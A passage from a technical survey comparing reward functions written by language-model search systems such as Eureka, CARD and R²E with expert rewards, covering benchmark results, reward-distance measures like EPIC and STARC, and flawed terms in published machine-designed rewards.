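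The language model then changes the chosen reward's structure or only its weights, combines it with other good rewards, reasons from the series of edits that led to it, or writes a deliberately different one. RF-Agent trains a policy on the new reward with PPO and passes the resulting fitness back up the tree.

Both Gao and colleagues and Chang and colleagues report unclipped averages that include the drawer task. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, agents opened the drawer in 12.3% of attempts with the expert reward and in every attempt with R²E's. This improvement is large and real, but the ratio between the two rates, 8.1, is unstable because success with the expert reward varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. If the expert reward's average had been 8%, the ratio would have been 12.5.

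The right-hand column below leaves the drawer out (arithmetic from the published scores).

| Search and language model | Experiment | Average score | Without FrankaCabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | Gao and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | Gao and colleagues | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | Gao and colleagues | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | Gao and colleagues | 2.68 | 1.34 |
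| Eureka, Qwen3-Max | Chang and colleagues | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent, Qwen3-Max | Chang and colleagues | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E, Qwen3-Max | Chang and colleagues | 2.49 | 1.36 |

Excluding the drawer task, the best searches gain about a third more than the expert reward does, while the published averages suggest they gain more than twice as much. Over half of the remaining lead comes from AllegroHand, a task in which a robot hand turns an object to one target orientation after another. Agents trained on the machine-designed rewards make about twice as many successful turns in a row as those trained on the expert reward. On most other tasks, the machine-designed rewards have a small lead.

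The ratio can also hide an improvement. Anymal, another four-legged robot, has to follow target speeds. Its error was 0.0232 with the expert reward and 0.0135 with R²E's, a reduction of 42%. R²E's normalized score is only 1.005, because the error with the sparse reward is almost 2 and the expert reward already removes nearly all of it.

Eureka did worse in these experiments than in Ma and colleagues' own. On Gao and colleagues' seven Isaac Gym tasks, it scored below the expert on four with GPT-4o-mini and on two, Ant and Humanoid, with GPT-4o. On ShadowHand, in which another robot hand turns an object, it clearly beat the expert with GPT-4o (12.27 against 8.56) but lost with Qwen3-Max in Chang and colleagues' experiment (4.93 against 6.94). Both groups gave Eureka 80 candidates per task, a fifth of the 400 that Ma and colleagues allowed. Both were also comparing it with their own systems,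 so they had less reason to get the best out of it. Even so, the results suggest that whether Eureka beats the expert on a given task depends on the language model, the number of candidates and luck.

Gao and colleagues also tested ten Bi-DexHands tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates each. They divided the tasks by how well the expert reward works. All the language-model searches did well on tasks where agents trained on the expert reward mostly fail. Among the tasks where those agents mostly succeed, Eureka reached less than half the expert's success rate on three: placing a block in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. RF-Agent matched the expert on these tasks or did slightly better. Much of the advantage of machine-designed rewards on this benchmark therefore seems to come from tasks whose expert reward is poor.

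### Results with other kinds of search

Automated methods had improved on hand-written rewards before language models could write reward functions. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, used evolutionary search to tune the numbers in reward templates that people had written. They tested the method on four MuJoCo control tasks with two learning algorithms and found improvements over the standard rewards, the largest on the harder tasks.

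A language model can also write fairly good rewards with almost no search. In *Text2Reward* (2023), Xie and colleagues gave a model a task description and a compact summary of the environment, and had it write the rewards. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting agents were about as successful as agents trained on expert rewards, or more successful.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, added a small amount of revision. Their system, CARD, works on one reward at a time:

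1. GPT-4 writes a reward, and CARD runs the code to check for errors.
2. CARD trains an agent and gives GPT-4 the success rates, the value of each term during training, and details of the agent's best and worst attempts.
3. GPT-4 revises the reward. CARD uses the new code to recalculate the rewards for attempts it has already recorded, and checks whether successful attempts earn more per step than failed ones.
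4. If they usually do, CARD trains a new agent. If not, it skips the training and sends GPT-4 the comparison instead.

The check in step 3 takes little compute because it needs no new training. It averages the reward over steps because successful attempts often end early, and a long failure could otherwise collect more reward just by lasting longer.

With two revisions, CARD matched or beat the expert reward on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, clearly beating it on three. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, against about 663,000 for Eureka. A third round of revision improved two of the harder tasks but considerably lowered success on two others.

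Cheng and colleagues compared DERL, the system with a trainable proposer, with an expert reward called RLVMR on text-based household and science tasks. DERL's basic version had the higher success rate at all six test levels. It led by about 2 percentage points on familiar household tasks (91.0% against 89.1%) and by almost 9 on types of household task that did not appear in training (65.0% against 56.3%). They took the RLVMR results from the original RLVMR paper instead of rerunning it.

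DERL's building blocks include step scores modelled on RLVMR's, so much of its advantage must lie in how it combines them. An agent trained on a plain average of the same building blocks scored only 30.5% on the unfamiliar household tasks. In mathematics, where the building blocks include checks on answer format, averaging them worked less well than rewarding correct answers alone. A model trained on the MATH problem set solved 59.1% of its test problems when rewarded only for correct answers, 54.9% with the average and 60.5% with DERL's formula. On the easier GSM8K problems, the same DERL model scored 83.2%, slightly below the 83.9% of a model rewarded simply for correctness and format.

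A second version of DERL chooses a new reward for each stage of training. It reached 98.2% on familiar science tasks, compared with 46.9% for RLVMR. RLVMR uses a single reward, so changing the reward during training may account for much of the gap.

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a language model writes rewards for a racing game from text instructions, a model that can interpret images judges the resulting driving, and people add feedback. The paper describes its agents as competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent trained with a reward that specialists wrote. This is a weaker claim than outperforming GT Sophy, but GT Sophy is a far stronger opponent than agents trained with most benchmark rewards.

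The table lists these results together.

| Designer | Tasks | Expert baseline | Result | Search budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faust and colleagues, 2019 | 4 control tasks | Standard MuJoCo rewards | Improvement, largest on harder tasks | A population of agents, fixed template |
| Text2Reward, 2023 | 17 manipulation tasks | Benchmark rewards | Similar or better on 13 | 1 candidate without human feedback |
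| Eureka, Ma and colleagues, 2023 | 29 robot tasks | Benchmark rewards | Level or better on 24 | 400 candidates |
| CARD, Sun and colleagues, 2024 | 12 manipulation tasks | Benchmark rewards | Level or better on 10 | 1 candidate and 2 revisions |
| Gran Turismo, 2025 | Racing | GT Sophy | Competitive | Search with human feedback |
| DERL (basic), Cheng and colleagues, 2025 | Household and science tasks | RLVMR | Better at all 6 test levels | 16 or 5 rounds of several candidates |
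| RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues, 2026 | 17 robot tasks | Benchmark rewards | Better on all 7 Isaac Gym tasks with GPT-4o | 80 or 512 candidates |
| R²E, Chang and colleagues, 2026 | 14 robot tasks | Benchmark rewards | Better on all 14 | 80 candidates |

### Whether the comparison is fair to experts

These results show that a search can usually find a reward that reaches at least the expert's F. That doesn't mean machines are better at designing rewards, because the machine and the expert worked under different conditions, some of which favour the machine and one of which favours the expert.

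The outer loop selects rewards by F, and researchers then grade the winner by F. Training new agents on the final reward, as Ma, Gao, Chang and their colleagues all do, corrects for a lucky top score. But an expert may have written a reward to serve aims that F leaves out. The expert's drawer reward, for example, penalises large motor commands, but a robot that yanks the drawer open can still get a perfect score on F. Agents trained on the expert reward may be gentler, but this doesn't raise their scores. The students' preference for the slower runner shows that F can miss something people care about, although both agents in that experiment had machine-designed rewards.

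Cheng and colleagues separate selection from grading most strictly. They choose a reward by its agents' success on a fifth of the training problems, then grade a new agent on test problems that the search never used. This rules out a reward that merely suits the problems it was selected on. It does not address aims that the success measure omits, because both stages use that measure.

The machine also gets many more attempts. Chang and colleagues varied R²E's budget, so it is possible to see when it passes the expert:

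| Candidates | Ant | AllegroHand |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (1 iteration) | 4.83 | 16.58 |
| 48 (3 iterations) | 5.76 | 20.63 |
| 80 (5 iterations) | 7.26 | 23.45 |
| 112 (7 iterations) | 7.68 | 24.07 |
| Expert reward | 6.33 | 11.37 |

On Ant, the expert's reward function beats the machine-designed ones when there are 48 candidates but loses when there are 80. On AllegroHand, 16 candidates are enough to beat the expert's easily. The number of candidates therefore determines which kind of reward wins on some tasks but not others.

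The people who wrote the benchmark rewards may not have worked very hard on every one. In the Bi-DexHands kettle task, agents trained with the expert reward succeed 11% of the time. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka this reward as a starting point, a single round of revision raised success to 91%. The revised code uses the same distances as the original, but it squashes those between the fingers and the handles and gives five times as much weight to bringing the spout to the bucket. Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at picking relevant variables and less good at building rewards from them. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that nobody had spent 16 training runs on improving the kettle reward.

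The learner's settings, by contrast, favour the expert rewards. Ma and colleagues used PPO settings that the benchmark designers had tuned to make the expert rewards work, and they suspect that this is why training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards. Gao and colleagues also kept the benchmarks' default settings. Neither group tuned the learner separately for each reward, so machine-designed rewards might do better still with settings of their own. The disadvantage is probably modest, however, because every candidate trains with the same settings, so the search favours rewards that suit them. Faust and colleagues report that, on equal training budgets, searching for a reward gave better policies than searching for learner settings.

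None of the experiments by Ma, Sun, Cheng, Gao, Chang and their colleagues gave a human expert the same number of training runs as the machine, or measured the hours spent on the expert reward. CARD comes closest to equal effort, since a person could easily write three versions of a reward and train an agent on each. Its results suggest that a language model does not need hundreds of attempts to match a benchmark's expert reward. But half of CARD's tasks came from Meta-World, whose expert rewards had been public for years and may have been in GPT-4's training data.

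Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from the expert reward on several Bi-DexHands tasks. The resulting rewards beat both the expert reward and ordinary Eureka on every task. Beating the expert reward is unsurprising, since the search starts with it and can keep it if it finds nothing better. The improvement over ordinary Eureka is more informative, because it means that the expert rewards, including some that worked badly, contained something useful that Eureka had not found on its own.

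## How closely machine and human rewards agree

If expert rewards contain something useful that Eureka's lack, the two kinds of reward must differ. How much they differ depends on how we define agreement.

### Four kinds of agreement

The strictest test of agreement between two reward functions is whether they have the same code. A more useful test is whether they give the same values on the same transitions, since different code can compute the same values. A transition is one step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. A looser test is whether they rank trajectories, which are whole sequences of transitions, in the same order. The loosest is whether they have the same optimal policy. In a world without chance, reward functions that pass one of these tests also pass the looser ones but may fail the stricter ones.

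*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why the loosest test, whether two rewards have the same optimal policy, may be too loose. Suppose an agent can reach A, B or C. One reward ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. The optimal policy under both is to go to A. But if the way to A is blocked, an agent following the second reward goes to C, which the first reward ranks last.

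### Eureka's correlation study

Ma and colleagues tested agreement in values on the nine Isaac Gym tasks, to check whether GPT-4 had merely made cosmetic changes to familiar rewards. The procedure was:

1. Train a policy on a Eureka reward and keep every transition from the training run.
2. Compute both the Eureka reward and the expert reward for each transition.
3. Calculate Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, between the two lists of values.
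4. Plot r against the Eureka reward's human normalized score.

The formula for r is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

where xᵢ is the Eureka reward for transition i, yᵢ is the expert reward for it, and x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. If the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, r is 1. If they lie on a falling one, r is −1, and if there is no linear relationship, r is 0.

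Most Eureka rewards correlated weakly with the expert's reward and had a higher fitness. The average correlation (r) fell as tasks became harder and had more variables. A few rewards had a negative r. One reward for ShadowHand had an r of −0.26 and a human normalized score of 1.45. The FrankaCabinet reward with the score of 11.98, whose largest term is exp(20x) for a drawer opening of x, had an r of −0.30. During that training run, steps with an above-average Eureka reward tended to have a below-average expert reward.

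Ma and colleagues suggest that expert rewards are less likely to be near optimal on hard tasks, leaving more room for rewards that are both different and better. This fits the Bi-DexHands results, where machine-designed rewards gain most on tasks with poor expert rewards. But the correlation study did not measure how far each expert reward was from optimal, and the correlation can be low for other reasons.

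### Other reasons for a low correlation

Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves r unchanged, but changing the weights of individual terms does change r. For example, if u and v vary independently and by the same amount, the r between the rewards 10u + v and u + 10v is only 20/101, or about 0.20. A task with more variables usually needs more terms, which gives two designers more weights to differ on. The average r could therefore fall on harder tasks even if the expert and machine rewards were equally good. The number of variables cannot be the whole explanation, though, because FrankaCabinet has only 23 inputs and ShadowHand has 211.

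Extreme values also strongly affect r, and Eureka's exponentials produce them. If the drawer's openings were spread evenly between shut and the success threshold, r between the opening x and the term exp(20x) works out to about 0.76, even though both always increase as the drawer opens. In a run where the drawer is mostly shut, a few steps with it wide open could largely determine r.

A rank correlation such as Spearman's would be 1 in this example, but two rewards can rank all outcomes the same way and still favour different policies when chance is involved. If one policy opens the drawer to the threshold half the time and otherwise leaves it shut, and another always opens it halfway to the threshold, both have the same average x. The average of exp(20x), however, is about 1,221 for the first and 49 for the second.

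The choice of data matters too, because every transition came from a policy that was learning from Eureka's reward. Eureka's drawer reward doesn't penalise motor commands, so an agent trained on it may pull hard as the drawer opens, which raises Eureka's reward and can lower the expert's. An agent trained on the expert reward would have a reason to avoid such steps, so r might be higher on its transitions. Measuring r again on data from both kinds of agent would show how much of the disagreement depends on which agent produced the data.

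### A negative correlation with the same optimal policy

Even with complete data, r can be negative for two rewards that have the same optimal policy. Consider a world with three states, A, B and C, in which the agent can move from A to B, from B back to A, or from B to the goal C, where the attempt ends. Only the move to C earns anything. Now add potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged, with Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3, Φ(C) = 0 and γ = 0.9:

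| Move | Original reward | Shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 2.7 |
| B→A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −3 |
| B→C | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 |

The original reward averages 0.33 and the shaped one averages −0.77. With each move counted once, the numerator of r is −1.23 and the denominator is 3.51, so r is about −0.35.

The best behaviour is still to go to C. From B, the original reward gives a return of 1 for going there directly and 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 for visiting A on the way. The shaped reward gives −2 for the direct route and −3 + 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.81 × (−2) = −2.19 for the detour. The direct route wins by 0.19 under both rewards. Two reward functions can therefore have a negative r and still lead to exactly the same best behaviour.

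### Comparing rewards after removing shaping

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to measure the distance between reward functions while ignoring shaping and scale. EPIC is a pseudometric, so the distance between two different functions can be zero (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025).

EPIC first converts each reward R into a standard form,

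C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for moving from s to a randomly chosen state with a randomly chosen action, and M is the average of m over all starting states. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers both R(s, a, s′) and m(s) by the same amount, so the change cancels. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way. EPIC then calculates r between the two standard forms and converts it into a distance from 0 to 1:

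D = √((1 − r)/2)

In the three-state world, suppose any move into C has a reward of 1 before shaping, including moves the agent cannot make, and all states are equally likely. For the original reward, m is 1/3 everywhere. For the shaped one, m is 1.23 at A and C and −1.77 at B, and M is 0.23. In standard form, the shaped reward for A→B is 2.7 + 0.9 × (−1.77) − 1.23 − 0.9 × 0.23 = −0.33. Both rewards have standard-form values of −0.33, −0.33 and 0.67 for the three moves, so r is 1 and the EPIC distance is 0. Without the conversion to standard form, the distance would be 0.82.

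A small EPIC distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. If π_A and π_B are the optimal policies for rewards R_A and R_B, and G_A is the expected return under R_A, then

G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of R_A's values. K is larger when the data for the comparison under-represent transitions that the two policies make. The guarantee works in only one direction, because rewards that are far apart can still have the same optimal policy. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid worlds, two rewards with a distance of 0.27 lead to the same route when every move succeeds, but when the agent can slip, the best route for one stays further from a cliff.

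Gleave and colleagues tested how well the distance predicts training results in a maze. They used transitions from random actions to measure each reward's distance from the true reward. They then trained new agents on each reward and scored them with the true one. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Score in the same maze | Score after moving the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
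| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

They also built a reward called Mirage to make the measure fail. It equals the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where its value is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random actions and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy, but 0.397 on a mixture of the two. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4. The measure can therefore miss a serious disagreement when the data cover a narrow range of behaviour, so a comparison of Eureka and expert rewards needs a mixture too.

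EPIC also helps to interpret Eureka's negative drawer correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the standard form is simpler when a reward depends only on the state after the move. The terms other than R(s, a, s′) then add up to a constant, which does not affect r. This also holds if the reward depends on the action as well. Eureka's drawer reward uses only the current positions of the arm and drawer, and the expert's adds the gripper's orientation and the motor commands. Shaping therefore cannot account for their r of −0.30. On the transitions that Ma and colleagues collected, the EPIC distance between the two is √(1.30/2), or about 0.81. The two rewards assign different values to those transitions, although they may still have the same optimal policy.

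### Taking the environment's physics into account

To calculate m, EPIC needs rewards for impossible moves, such as A→C in the three-state world. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that a reward learned from data may give meaningless values for these moves, for example when a home robot teleports across a room. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to choose likely next states instead of random ones. It still removes shaping, and most of the transitions it uses are physically possible or nearly so. In simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

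This objection is probably less serious for rewards written as code. A formula for the distance between a hand and a handle gives a sensible number wherever the hand is. But a term like exp(20x) gives an enormous value if x is outside the drawer's physical range, and a few such values could dominate the comparison.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) starts from the result that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution among the possible next states. Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's different results without changing their average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 2 are equivalent to rewards of 1 and 1.

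A STARC metric removes all three before it measures a distance. One way to remove shaping and redistribution is to pick any policy π and compute

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

where V(s) is the return that π earns from s under R, and the average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to. In the three-state world, let π be the policy that goes straight to C. Both the original and the shaped reward then become 0 for A→B, −0.19 for B→A and 0 for B→C. These numbers are what each move gains or loses compared with following π. The metric then divides each result by its overall size and measures the distance between them.

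Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward in place of the other. They also show that EPIC gives neither bound under their definition of loss, which covers all pairs of policies, not just optimal ones. The lower bound makes large distances informative as well as small ones. However, a STARC distance applies only to one set of environment dynamics, whereas EPIC's standard form does not depend on the dynamics.

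### Comparing how rewards rank trajectories

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward with a person's preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient takes pairs of trajectories, or of probability mixtures of trajectories, and checks whether the person and the reward prefer the same one:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

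P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

In one example, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked under this reward. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings match on the other five pairs, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

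Potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair start in the same state or have the same distribution of starting states. In the three-state world, the original reward gives 1 for B→C and 0.9 for A→B→C, so B→C ranks higher. The shaped reward gives −2 for B→C and 0.9 for A→B→C, which reverses the order.

Two small experiments suggest that the coefficient helps people design rewards. In the first, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of human-written rewards for a version of Hungry-Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. In the second, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a lunar lander. Agents landed on the pad in 63%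 of attempts with rewards from the six people who saw the coefficient, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups are so small that the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The same formula can compare two reward functions without a person. It can also compare the expert reward and the machine-designed one with a ranking of trajectories by F, which would show whether r is low because the machine-designed reward departs from F or because the expert's does. CARD uses a simple version of this in its reward search when it checks that successful attempts earn more per step than failed ones.

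### Later comparisons of human and machine rewards

Ma and colleagues' 2023 figures cover rewards that one language model wrote for nine tasks, so they may not hold for newer systems. Most tests of the distance measures described above used other kinds of reward. Gleave and colleagues compared hand-written and learned rewards, and Wulfe and colleagues studied learned ones. The 2023 work on vision-language models comes closer to machine design. It applied EPIC to a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, but that reward is a neural network's output, not code from a search.

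In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) compare expert and machine rewards by the behaviour they produce. They used GPT-5 to design rewards with Eureka and with their own system, RDA, which shows the model videos of each trained agent. GPT-4.1 then rated how well videos of the final agents matched the written instructions. On 12 tabletop tasks, both systems received good ratings and had higher success rates than the expert rewards. On four humanoid tasks, Eureka and RDA had similar success rates, but Eureka's agents followed the instructions less closely. For example, one threw a package it was supposed to push.

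These results show that two rewards can produce quite different behaviour but about the same F. The ratings probably favour RDA somewhat, because RDA also selects its rewards using a vision-language model's ratings of videos. The ratings measure agreement with an instruction, so they don't show how closely the machine's reward values match the expert's.

### Whether the language model had already read the expert rewards

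Comparing a machine-designed reward with an expert's is less informative if the language model learned the expert's reward in training. Eureka removes the reward code from its prompt, but a model that learned the code in training could still reproduce it.

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data could not have included the two benchmarks' code because the data's cutoff date was September 2021. This argument doesn't apply to rewards for older versions of the benchmarks' tasks, or to the extra test on the MuJoCo humanoid, whose official reward comes from OpenAI Gym, a collection of tasks from 2016. GPT-4's training data could easily have included that reward, although the humanoid moved faster when trained with Eureka's version.

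The correlations are of limited use for detecting copying. They were lower on tasks that are less common in the research literature, as one would expect if GPT-4 remembered rewards for the common ones, but the less common tasks also tended to have more variables. A high r on a simple task is weak evidence of copying, because any sensible reward for keeping a pole upright, for example, is likely to involve the pole's angle. A low r makes wholesale copying unlikely but does not rule out borrowed terms, since 10u + v and u + 10v have the same terms and an r of 0.20.

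Ma and colleagues also trained a robot hand to spin a pen, a task for which the benchmarks had no expert reward. An agent first used a Eureka reward to learn to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further on a sequence of orientations that make up a spin, and it completed many spins in a row. This is better evidence that Eureka can do more than recall an existing reward. But the task is not entirely new. Ma and colleagues made it by replacing the cube in ShadowHand with a pen, so a reward for turning a cube to a target would serve much of the same purpose.

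The argument from dates does not hold for newer models. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o and Chang and colleagues used Qwen3-Max, both released years after Isaac Gym and its expert rewards became public. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5, released in 2025, on benchmarks published in 2024. The training data for these models may also include Eureka's own rewards, several of which Ma and colleagues printed in full. A term that looks like a new model's invention could therefore have come from an earlier search. This weakens claims that a model designed a reward independently of human experts more than it weakens comparisons between two searches that use the same model, since both searches draw on the same training data. A better test of independence would use new tasks whose expert rewards stay private until the search is over.

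## New and counterintuitive terms in machine-designed rewards

A term in a machine-designed reward is new if it rewards or penalises something that expert rewards for the task do not, so a familiar term written in unfamiliar code does not count. In CatchUnderarm, a Bi-DexHands task in which one hand throws an object to the other, the expert reward is exp(−0.2(50x + θ)), where x is the object's distance from its goal and θ is the angle between its orientation and the goal orientation. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 this reward to improve, the best revision was exp(−0.25 · 50x) · exp(−0.1θ). This simplifies to exp(−12.5x − 0.1θ), which differs from the expert's exp(−10x − 0.2θ) only in the weights on x and θ.

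A small edit can also reverse what a term rewards. In the ShadowHand task, a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation. An early Eureka reward for this task added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the total, so the reward increased as the fingers moved away. A later version used exp(−10 × distance) instead, which increases as the fingers get closer.

The differences between machine-designed and expert rewards fall into four kinds:

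| Kind of difference | Example from Eureka |
|---|---|
| Scale or functional form | The drawer reward grows as exp(20x) with the opening x |
| Multiplied or gated terms | A ShadowHand reward multiplies an orientation score by a fingertip score |
| Omitted expert terms | The drawer reward ignores the gripper's orientation and the size of motor commands |
| Effect contrary to the stated purpose | A "penalty for large angular velocities" almost vanishes at high speeds |

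Human-written rewards also contain unusual scales, products and gates (conditions that switch a term on or off). For example, MotrixLab's drawer reward is exponential, and the expert reward for the Bi-DexHands kettle task has a gate.

When a reward multiplies terms instead of adding them, an agent can't make up for a near-zero score on one term with a high score on another, because the product stays near zero. DERL, the 2025 system with a trainable proposer, can write formulas such as g₁ + g₂·(g₃/2) − g₄/3. In this formula, good steps early in an attempt count only if good steps in the middle follow, and good steps at the end lower the reward.

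Three of the rewards published by Ma and colleagues show how such terms behave. The values below were calculated from the reward formulas, not from new training runs.

### A drawer reward dominated by one term

Eureka's FrankaCabinet reward is 1/(1 + 20h) + exp(−20(l + r)) + exp(20x), where h is the gripper's distance from the handle, l and r are the two fingers' distances from it, and x is how far the drawer is open. The code has no stages, but the terms take effect one after another. The first works from far away, rising from 0.09 when the gripper is 0.5 from the handle to 0.50 at a distance of 0.05. The second is close to zero until both fingers are almost at the handle. The third stays at 1 while the drawer is shut, so only the first two can guide the arm until the drawer starts to open.

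Once the drawer moves, the third term takes over:

| Opening x | exp(20x) | MotrixLab's human-written term, 20(exp(x) − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 403 | 7.0 |
| 0.39 | 2,441 | 9.5 |

Once the drawer is open by about 0.11, each further 0.01 adds more reward than the combined maximum of the first two terms. The terms in both columns reward the same thing and grow faster as the drawer opens, so exp(20x) is a familiar term on an extreme scale by the definition above.

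The scale also makes the omitted terms matter less, because a penalty on motor commands would have to be very large to affect an agent that earns hundreds of points per step from the drawer.

### A hand reward with two errors

The second reward is for ShadowHand, and its values correlate negatively with the expert's. It represents orientations as quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe the same orientation when all four signs are reversed. The code computes d, the dot product of the object's quaternion and the goal's, which is 1 or −1 when the object is in the goal orientation and 0 when it is half a turn away.

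A correct score would therefore depend on the size of d and ignore its sign. Eureka's code uses exp(−0.5 · min(d, 1 − d)), which gives:

| d | True angle from the goal | Orientation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 120° | 0.78 |
| 0 | 180° | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 120° | 1.28 |
| −1 | 0° | 1.65 |

An object in exactly the right orientation can score 1.00 or 1.65, and one half a turn off also scores 1.00. According to a comment in the code, min(d, 1 − d) lies between 0 and 1, but it lies between −1 and 0.5.

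The fingertip score has a different fault. A fingertip less than 0.1 from the object's centre scores exp(−10 × distance), which falls from 0.61 at a distance of 0.05 to 0.37 just inside the 0.1 limit. Beyond the limit, the code multiplies the distance by zero, so the fingertip scores the full 1. The reward averages the five scores, multiplies the average by the orientation score, and subtracts 0.5 if any fingertip is beyond the limit.

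With an orientation score of 1 and all five fingertips 0.05 from the centre, the total is 0.61. Moving one finger out of range cuts it to 0.19, because of the subtraction. Each further finger that moves away raises the total by 0.08, up to 0.50 when all five are out of range. At an orientation score of 1.65, the total is higher with all five fingers out of range (1.15) than with all five at 0.05 (1.00).

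This reward nevertheless has a human normalized score of 1.45. One possible reason, based on the table, is that the orientation score rises steadily as the object approaches the goal when d is negative, so half of the scale works properly. If the simulator tracks the signs continuously, an agent that starts at a positive d can reach the high end by turning the object the long way round, and a success test based on the true angle would still count this as a success. The total is also positive in most positions, so the agent collects more reward by keeping the object in the hand longer.

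Another ShadowHand reward has nearly the opposite flaw. Its orientation score, exp(−20 · |d − 1|/2), is 1 at d = 1 and about two billionths at d = −1. The agent trained on it still reached a fitness of 9.29. The expert code for CatchUnderarm, by contrast, ignores the sign when calculating the angle.

### A speed penalty that fades with speed

Eureka then tried to improve the reward that had scored 9.29. GPT-4 proposed a penalty for large angular velocities to encourage stable spinning, and wrote

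penalty = exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω > 5, otherwise 0

where ω is the object's angular speed. The minus sign in the exponent makes the penalty shrink as the object spins faster. It is 0.90 at a speed of 5.01, 0.37 at 5.1, 0.007 at 5.5 and about 0.00005 at 6. An agent can avoid it by staying below 5 or by going well above.

Fitness rose from 9.29 to 10.43 with the new term. The same formula appears in the ShadowHand reward that Ma and colleagues use to illustrate Eureka's improvements, but with a threshold of 0.5, a slower decay and a weight of 0.2. There it mostly penalises slow turning, at speeds between about 0.5 and 1, and does not affect fast turning.

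A penalty that worked as GPT-4 described would have to grow with speed, as 1 − exp(−10(ω − 5)) does. That version might well have lowered F, the number of targets the hand reaches in a row, because a slower hand may reach fewer before time runs out. The faulty penalty may have survived because it has so little effect.

### Discoveries or harmless errors

Ma and colleagues present the negatively correlated rewards as evidence that Eureka can find design principles that contradict human intuition. The fitness scores show that the complete rewards work, but not that the odd terms are responsible. The outer loop selects whole reward functions, so a useless or mildly harmful term can remain alongside good ones.

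An ablation would separate the two possibilities. It would train the same learner, with the same budget, on the original reward, a version without the odd term, and a version with the term corrected to match its description.

| Fitness without the term | Fitness with the corrected term | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Harmless error |
| Same | Lower | Harmless error that the correction makes harmful |
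| Lower | Same or higher | Useful variable, faulty formula |
| Lower | Lower | Discovery |
| Higher | Any | Harmful term that survived |

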